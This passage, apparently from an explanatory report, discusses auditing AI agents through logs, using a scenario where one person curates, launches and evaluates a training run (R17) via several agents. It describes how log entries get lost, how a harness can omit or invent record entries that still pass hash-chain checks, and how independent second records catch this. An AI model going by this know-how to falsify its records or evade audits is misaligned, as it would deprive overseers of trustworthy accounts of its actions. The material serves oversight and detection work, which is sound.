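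Zhao (2026) describes a way to report such gaps in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. An auditor specifies the claim, the policy, the period and the records needed to decide the claim, then calls it contradicted, supported or undecidable. For example, the full log contradicts the claim that nobody who curated or launched R17 also evaluated it. Two trustworthy entries are enough, one showing that Ana curated R17 and one showing that she evaluated it. If the log has no subject IDs, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should report which record is missing rather than report that no violation was found.

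Supporting the claim takes much more evidence than contradicting it. The auditor needs to know that each log entry is attributed to the right person and that the log includes every relevant action on R17, since any missing action could have broken the rule.

Zhao also found that the working-group version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft requires a log to record the action but not details such as an email's recipient. On R17, a log with only the minimum fields could show that `7c2e` wrote to the dataset without showing which file it wrote. The investigator would then need the storage service's signed file records to connect the agent to any doctored examples.

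### Entries that never reach the log

Entries can go missing even if nobody deletes them. When several processes in Jing's system wrote to one log file at the same time, some of the records disappeared:

| Processes writing at once | Records lost (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66 |
| 4 | 21.93 |
| 8 | 31.32 |

The tests also left 12 damaged lines, which the system skipped without warning when it read the log. Jing fixed the loss with a file lock, which makes each process wait its turn. With the lock, no records disappeared in repeated tests with up to eight processes, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

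These figures come from one implementation on one Windows machine, so they do not predict how much log data another company would lose. A developer with thousands of agents would probably use a logging service designed for many writers, but it should still test that service under a realistic load. Jing's log was complete when the same system handled one action at a time, so a lighter test could miss the problem.

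Random losses would rarely remove every log entry from an agent that made many. If each entry had a 31.32 per cent chance of disappearing, independently of the others, an agent with five entries would vanish from the log only about 0.3 per cent of the time. But a role change might leave just one entry, which would disappear almost a third of the time. The company could detect most such gaps by having each log writer number its entries in order.

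A program can also write a false record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness omit the model's reply from its own record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence to the record in another 14. They had protected the record with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because verification checks only whether the record changed after the harness wrote it.

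In a separate test with one alteration in each altered record, careful reading missed more than half of the altered records. An AI model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the clean ones.

Dai and colleagues got much better results by keeping a second record, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

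On R17, the storage service can keep the second record. If a write appears in its log but not in the curation agent's, or the reverse, the investigator knows which write to examine. But the comparison is useful only if different people control the two logs, because a launcher operator who could also edit the storage service's log could make them match.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the system runs an action only after writing a record of it to an append-only store, where nobody can change or remove entries. Every action that goes through the system then has a record, but an action that takes another route may leave none. The record shows that the system allowed the action, but not whether the action took effect. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in L3M, which can crash after an action takes effect but before logging the result.

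### Finding out after the run

By the time the investigator connects Ana to all four agents, R17 has finished training and its model may already be in use. Refusing a token to Ana's evaluation agent would have prevented the conflict, whereas the log can only help the company detect it. If the company runs the same search automatically before each release decision, it can detect the conflict in time to hold back the checkpoint and have someone else evaluate it. A search after release can help limit the damage, but customers may already have flawed code.

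The entries also don't show what Ana intended. She may have planted the behaviour, or she may have filled in for Chloe at their manager's request without thinking about the rule. Either would leave the same four entries. Zhao makes a similar point about approvals, that a logged confirmation cannot show what the person understood or meant.

Ana's instructions to her agents would be better evidence if the company kept them. A request to skip every test that mentions the firm would be suspicious, though she might have had good reason to think those tests were faulty. The investigator can still conclude that nobody independent evaluated R17, which is reason enough to test the model again whatever Ana intended.
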